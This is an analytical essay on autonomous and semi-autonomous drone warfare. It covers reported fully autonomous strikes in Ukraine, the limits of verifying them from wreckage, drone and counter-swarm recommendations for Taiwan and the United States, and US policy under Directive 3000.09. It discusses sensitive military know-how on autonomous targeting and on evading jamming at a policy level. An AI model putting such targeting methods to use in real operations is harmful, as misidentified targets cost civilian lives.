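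How much human control makes sense also depends on the target. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception, and in a mass attack, people could die while it waited for approval. Pettyjohn's remarks about clutter help explain why this case is easier, since the sky is emptier than the ground. The target also has nobody aboard.

At CSIS, Bondar and her co-author argue that software which gathers sensor data and assigns targets across a whole force should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without a person. By that standard, a drone that only steers itself to a target could be part of a fully autonomous system. Pettyjohn's missile comparison does not cover that case, because it assumes that a human selected the target.

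### Whether the bounds hold

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Those incentives are strong. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, and Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, wanted operators off the battlefield, with full drone autonomy as the ultimate objective.

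Ukraine's reasons for restraint may not last, either. Bondar told Nover that Ukrainians keep a human in the loop more for safety than for ethics. If so, the argument for keeping one there weakens as the software improves. That would follow the gradual path Pettyjohn described, and she does not say in her essay where an army should stop along it.

Ukrainian forces may have crossed the line within months of the essay. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said that they had tested fully autonomous drones near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) recounts that ten quadcopters flew to the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They cut their communications link and switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". InternetUA's *Україна провела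 випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers.

Kokhanovskyy is a drone maker, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The deaths were inferred from bodies found afterwards on a front where artillery and piloted drones were also killing people. It is also unclear what the other drones hit, or whether they did better than human pilots would have. It is plausible that someone tried this, but the account is poor evidence that the technology worked. Kokhanovskyy himself described the test as a one-off, and a Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

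Ukraine's official position may not match what its forces do. Small Wars Journal reports that the country prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with lock-on software or with Octopus. Bondar had said in 2025 that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, only a white paper without legal force.

Better evidence comes from a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to the station, and its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, picked the final target. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching its target. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous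 Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

The strike meets one of Pettyjohn's conditions, because the software was limited to one site and the last stretch of a flight. It arguably fails her other condition, that a human select the target, because no person picked the object the drone was to hit. The answer depends on whether the target was the petrol station or the tank, and Pettyjohn gives no way to decide in her essay. If the crew had entered the tank's coordinates instead, the drone would have been a small cruise missile. The deaths are weak evidence about machine judgement, because people chose to attack a petrol station in a city and the drone's error was failing to avoid a building. But the same software can also look for tanks along a whole street, so a commander could widen the search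 without a new drone.

Such attacks remained unusual. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation into the strike, reports that until then both armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets an operator had chosen. Ukraine said Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Fedorov said Ukraine was running its own tests in Crimea.

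### What outsiders can check

Pettyjohn writes that only a drone's operator can observe whether a person or a program chose the target. Wreckage can sometimes provide partial evidence, as it did in the Zaporizhzhia investigation. Ukrainian investigators told the newspaper that the drones had no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that about six had flown together without transmitting radio signals. A minicomputer aboard held unencrypted images of the terrain and code showing what kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

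Without a link, no pilot could have chosen the tank during the flight or called off the attack. But a Shahed flying to fixed coordinates can't be recalled either, so the lack of a link alone would not prove autonomy in Pettyjohn's sense. The code matters more because it shows that the drone could select targets, though it doesn't show what the drone did in its last seconds.

All of this comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed modules from two other drones, and their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin, a civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but this does not establish what software it was running. Russia could make the next investigation much harder just by encrypting the module.

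Mako points out that autonomous drones may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny. In the Ukrainian test, for example, the drones had cut their link, and the only public evidence is one manufacturer's account. It can be even harder to prove that a human chose the target. A semi-autonomous drone has an antenna and may carry the same computer as an autonomous one. If its software can also pick targets, the wreck may not show whether the pilot used that function. A recording of the pilot's screen could show this, but usually only the army that launched the drone would have a copy.

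## What Pettyjohn recommends, and the rival policies

Pettyjohn has made separate recommendations for Ukraine, Taiwan and the United States, and how much autonomy she recommends depends mostly on how far the drones must fly. A pilot can fly a cheap drone a few miles, close to its target, and let software guide it the rest of the way. A drone that has to cross hundreds of miles of ocean relies more on software and costs more.

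### Ukraine and Taiwan

In March 2024 Pettyjohn urged the United States and Europe to help Ukraine develop software for semi-autonomous FPV drones. Both armies built most of their drones from commercial technology, so each soon matched the other's innovations. But Russia had been worse at integrating commercial software into its weapons, so she thought terminal guidance might give Ukraine "a more durable advantage". She also wanted the West to help Ukraine move from small workshops to industrial production, which would mean picking the best designs and dropping the rest.

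Her judgement of Russian software has partly held up. CSIS reports that Russian military theorists themselves name Delta, the Ukrainian software that combines sensor data into a shared picture of the battlefield, as a clear Ukrainian advantage, and that Moscow is urgently building an equivalent. But CSIS puts Russia closest to full autonomy on board the drone, where terminal guidance runs. In August 2026 Pettyjohn said in Fresh Air's *Why does the U.S. military seem stymied in the war with Iran?* (2026) that Russia had emulated Ukraine "more quickly than I would have anticipated". She was talking about drones in general, but her remark probably applies to guidance software too.

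The production problem has also persisted. She told Fresh Air that Russia was making more than 6,000 Gerans (its version of the Shahed) a month, while almost every Ukrainian front-line unit still had its own drone shop. She sees some value in the resulting variety, since many different drones are harder to counter than one standard model.

Pettyjohn and her co-authors recommend that Taiwan acquire large numbers of FPV drones and invest in terminal guidance for places where China would try to disrupt radio signals. In CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), they propose that Taiwanese ground forces use these drones against Chinese troops as they land. The fighting would be at short range, so the cheapest models would be enough. They also want Taiwan to start training operators immediately and to buy kamikaze drone boats. Ukraine had used such boats, together with antiship missiles, to deny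 Russia control of parts of the Black Sea.

The same short range makes small drones awkward for the United States, because moving them to Taiwan after a war began would tie up scarce transport and expose it to attack. The authors suggest that Washington consider storing some on the island in peacetime, but warn that this sensitive step carries geostrategic risk.

### Drones against an invasion fleet

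The boldest recommendation for the United States is to invest in autonomous kamikaze drones for attacking ships. Pettyjohn and her co-authors argue that affordable drones with "relatively simple autonomy" could overwhelm the Chinese navy's air defences and damage or destroy an invasion fleet. A ship carries a limited number of interceptors and can engage only so many targets at once, so some drones in a large enough attack will get through even if the defences work well.

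Missiles could do the same job, but the United States has too few of them. Pettyjohn told Fresh Air that in wargames before the war with Iran, American forces typically ran out of long-range antiship missiles within seven to ten days. The war has since used up many of the weapons they would need. Cheaper drones would help, although she warned that the distances in the Pacific mean "they're not going to be super cheap".

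The recommendation does not specify who would choose each ship. If an operator picked one from surveillance pictures and the drone only had to home in on it, the drone would be semi-autonomous. If the crew launched it to find and attack any landing ship in the strait, it would be fully autonomous by Scharre's definition. Long flights favour the second arrangement because the ship moves in the meantime. A ship sailing at 15 knots covers about 83 kilometres in three hours, so a slow drone with a three-hour flight must either receive updated coordinates over a link, which China would try to jam, or be allowed to search.

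Ships are at least easier for machines to recognize than troops, because there is less clutter at sea. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that he finds it easier to imagine algorithms that accurately target ships or planes than ones that attack individual people, let alone ones that judge whether a person is a combatant. A warship is large, belongs to one of a limited number of classes and cannot hide in a treeline. Chinese and American warships also differ in design, whereas Russia and Ukraine drive the same Soviet-designed tanks.

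Objects are easier to identify at sea, but the strait is full of merchant ships, and an invader might carry troops on civilian ferries. A commander also needs to know how a ship is being used, and software could recognise a ferry perfectly without detecting whether it carried soldiers or ordinary passengers.

The authors want the Pentagon to train large numbers of drone pilots, because most American drones would probably remain remotely piloted or semi-autonomous. Bondar, the CSIS researcher, agrees that skill is needed. In WFAE's *As small attack drones become vital in warfare* (2026), she says Ukrainian soldiers attribute 80 percent of a strike mission's success to the operator, "despite all the cool software". That sounds more like a rule of thumb than a measurement, and it seems to conflict with CSIS's claim that autonomous navigation multiplies the success rate. Both could be true if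 the skill lies mainly in the work before lock-on, which includes planning the flight, keeping the link and finding the target.

### Defending against drones that jamming no longer stops

An enemy can use terminal guidance to get past jamming too. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that a drone that transmits nothing also escapes the radio detectors that most Russian and Ukrainian soldiers carry. The defender loses both a cheap warning and a cheap defence, and has to find the drone with radar, microphones or cameras and then destroy it.

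Pettyjohn and Campbell ran a tabletop exercise to examine how well American defences might work 42 days into a war over Taiwan, when both sides had used up their best long-range missiles. Three teams of players planned the defence of US Marines on the Japanese island of Yonaguni and of air bases on Mindanao in the Philippines. The organisers then tested each plan against scripted Chinese attacks. The hardest attack on Yonaguni was an autonomous swarm of about 220 FPV drones launched from drone boats.

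Yonaguni covers less than 11 square miles, so its defences could protect one another, and they coped with the first two attacks. On Mindanao the bases were about 100 miles apart, with too few short-range weapons to cover them all. Pettyjohn and Campbell concluded that any defence which shoots at drones one by one will eventually run out of ammunition or fail to re-aim in time. The exercise could not show that China has such a swarm, or how well it would work, because the organisers imagined the Chinese drones, estimated their ranges from similar systems and wrote the attacks to vary in difficulty. But the problem of re-aiming doesn't depend on those details.

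Pettyjohn and Campbell prefer high-power microwaves for defending against swarms. A microwave weapon emits a pulse that disables the electronics of many small drones at once, whether or not they have a pilot. Its range is only a few kilometres, it can damage friendly electronics, and if it fails there is no time to try anything else. Pettyjohn and Campbell therefore treat it as the last layer of a defence. They also expect China to harden some drones against it. Lasers, like microwaves, need no ammunition, but they have to stay aimed at one target at a time, and dust or humidity weakens the beam.

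For the layers farther out, they recommend guns with shells that burst near the target, and guided rockets, which cost less than $20,000 each, compared with $450,000 to $1 million for a short-range missile. Pettyjohn told Fresh Air that fighter jets armed with such rockets had been among the most useful defences in the Middle East, but flying the jets costs far more than the rockets, and the jets depend on bases that Iran can hit. Because some drones will get through anyway, the recommendations also include nets, shelters and camouflage, which may confuse a drone's recognition software.

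They want AI on the defending side as well. They expect large attacks to overwhelm American operators, who identified and engaged drones manually at the time of the report. They propose software that combines sensor data, recommends which weapon should fire at which target, and automates more of the engagement. They call this decision support, but the proposal does not settle whether a person would still approve each shot.

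In the February 2026 CNAS commentary *America Isn't Ready for a Drone War*, Pettyjohn and Campbell report that troops defending American bases in Iraq and Syria shot down 80 percent of more than 100 drones, with less than two minutes' warning. One drone that got through killed three soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. At the same interception rate, 40 drones from a salvo of 200 would get through, and the exercise suggests that the rate would fall.

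### How fast the United States should buy

Pettyjohn expresses the most urgency about defence, where she and Campbell write that the Pentagon is "running out of time". For attack drones she recommends mass production and the capacity to replace losses quickly, but gives no annual number or deadline. She told Fresh Air that missile manufacturers usually need a year or two to raise output, and that they hesitate to expand because the Pentagon may order a hundred missiles one year and none the next. This suggests one reason to start drone production early.

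The Pentagon now plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years through its Drone Dominance programme, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. That averages roughly $2,900 each, several times the price of the Ukrainian FPV drones in Pettyjohn's 2024 report. She blames much of the American price on a rule against Chinese parts. Chinese companies dominate the market for small drones, so American firms have to find scarcer components and end up with inferior drones that cost more.

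By April 2026 the Pentagon had ordered the first 30,000 drones. Bondar told WFAE that Ukraine makes six million drones a year, so it could build the programme's full order in about three weeks. She still called the programme a good first step, because American troops urgently need drones to train with. Training seems the best use for them, since drones in storage go out of date quickly and most small drones can't reach Taiwan from American bases. The programme therefore serves Pettyjohn's recommendation on pilots better than her recommendation on ships.

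### What American policy requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, governs autonomy in American weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon much as Scharre does, as one that, once activated, picks and attacks targets without an operator's help. Horowitz explains that the directive bans no type of weapon and does not restrict research or prototypes. All semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons must pass tests showing that they work as intended with minimal failures. Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The reviewers check, among other things, that troops can use the weapon lawfully.

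A drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has chosen would need only the ordinary tests, while an antiship drone that chose which ship to attack would also need the senior reviews. Weapons that defend bases and ships are exempt from those reviews, so much of the automated defence that Pettyjohn and Campbell want could probably avoid the reviews.

The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Officials often say that American policy requires a human in the loop, but Horowitz says his office deliberately left those words out of the directive. His oldest example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended ships since 1980. When more missiles arrive than the operator can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode. The operator decides that the situation calls for that mode but does not approve each shot.

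Horowitz extends this reasoning to a future missile that uses AI to search for an aircraft after launch, and then to an uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends to shoot down enemy bombers. In each case an accountable person authorises the attack beforehand. The missile differs little from the AIM-120, since it acts alone only briefly. The uncrewed aircraft may search for much longer, and could fire hours after the commander judged the attack to be right. Horowitz accepts that testing would have to show it could identify bombers accurately, but an accurate drone can still carry out an order that no longer makes sense.

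In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, the president told the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS reports that the memorandum makes every level of command accountable and requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct what they do. Bondar and her co-author want the update to cover the software that assigns targets across a force as well as the drones that attack them.

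Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is also reorganising the forces that will use these weapons. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027. Until then a team called Project Agincourt will try out ways for soldiers and companies to develop weapons together. The services are also creating career paths for specialists in autonomy, which would help with the skills shortage. Pettyjohn earlier worried that Ukraine's separate drone service might make drones harder to combine with other weapons, and the same concern applies to the new command.

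### A treaty, a company's refusal and faster adoption

Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, wants binding international rules. Its *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urges governments to strengthen a draft treaty banning and regulating autonomous weapons, which they were discussing in Geneva under the Convention on Conventional Weapons. The organisation argues that such weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they cannot read subtle signs of human intention. It shares Mako's concern about who answers for a mistake, and warns that biased algorithms could disproportionately harm women, people of colour and people with disabilities.

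These arguments are strongest for weapons that target people and weaker for those that attack warships, though warships also have people aboard. A treaty would also have to deal with weapons whose wreckage may not show whether a person or the weapon chose the target. The convention works by consensus, so a state developing autonomous weapons can block an agreement.

The AI company Anthropic set limits on the use of its products in a contract. According to Human Rights Watch, it refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous weapons, by which it meant weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026. Hegseth ordered that the company be labelled a "supply chain risk", and the department soon signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI that allows "any lawful use". Since the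 directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, the deal leaves room for the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic had refused to support.

In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says he has "no problem" with what Anthropic said but objects to the term "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knows what it means. The AI-guided missile in his own article is hard to classify, because a person launches it but the software finds the target. To enforce Anthropic's limit, a supplier would have to decide whether it covers that missile.

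The Pentagon's own rule may also have loosened. Human Rights Watch says a January 2026 memo "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement, which Horowitz relies on to defend the policy. The directive itself was still in force in June, when NSPM-11 ordered its revision.

Paul Scharre wants the military to adopt autonomous technology faster but test it better, and he sees a role for international limits. According to CNAS's *UN, Red Cross Call for Rules on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2026), he discussed on CNN that August the dangers of handing targeting to machines and how other countries could help prevent the worst outcomes. Faster adoption leaves less time for testing, and realistic tests are hard to arrange. Pettyjohn told Fresh Air that the United States and many European countries restrict jamming in training because it can disrupt air traffic and civilian GPS, yet a drone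 meant to survive jamming needs to be tested under it. She and Campbell also complain that the Pentagon tests its counter-drone prototypes against unrealistic imitations of enemy drones, which gives it false confidence.

Pettyjohn takes no position on an autonomous weapons treaty, Directive 3000.09 or the Anthropic dispute in her March 2024 essay, the February 2026 commentary or the Fresh Air interview. Her silence doesn't show what she thinks about these issues, since the essay predates the dispute and the interviewer did not ask about any of them. Scharre's views are not evidence of hers either, because CNAS takes no institutional positions.

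She and her co-authors do take a position on one international agreement, the Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits exports of large drones and missiles. In the Taiwan report, they recommend loosening its controls so that allies can get the drones they need. They also recommend looking for other ways to slow the spread of drones. The regime restricts drones by range and payload, regardless of whether a person or a machine chooses the target.
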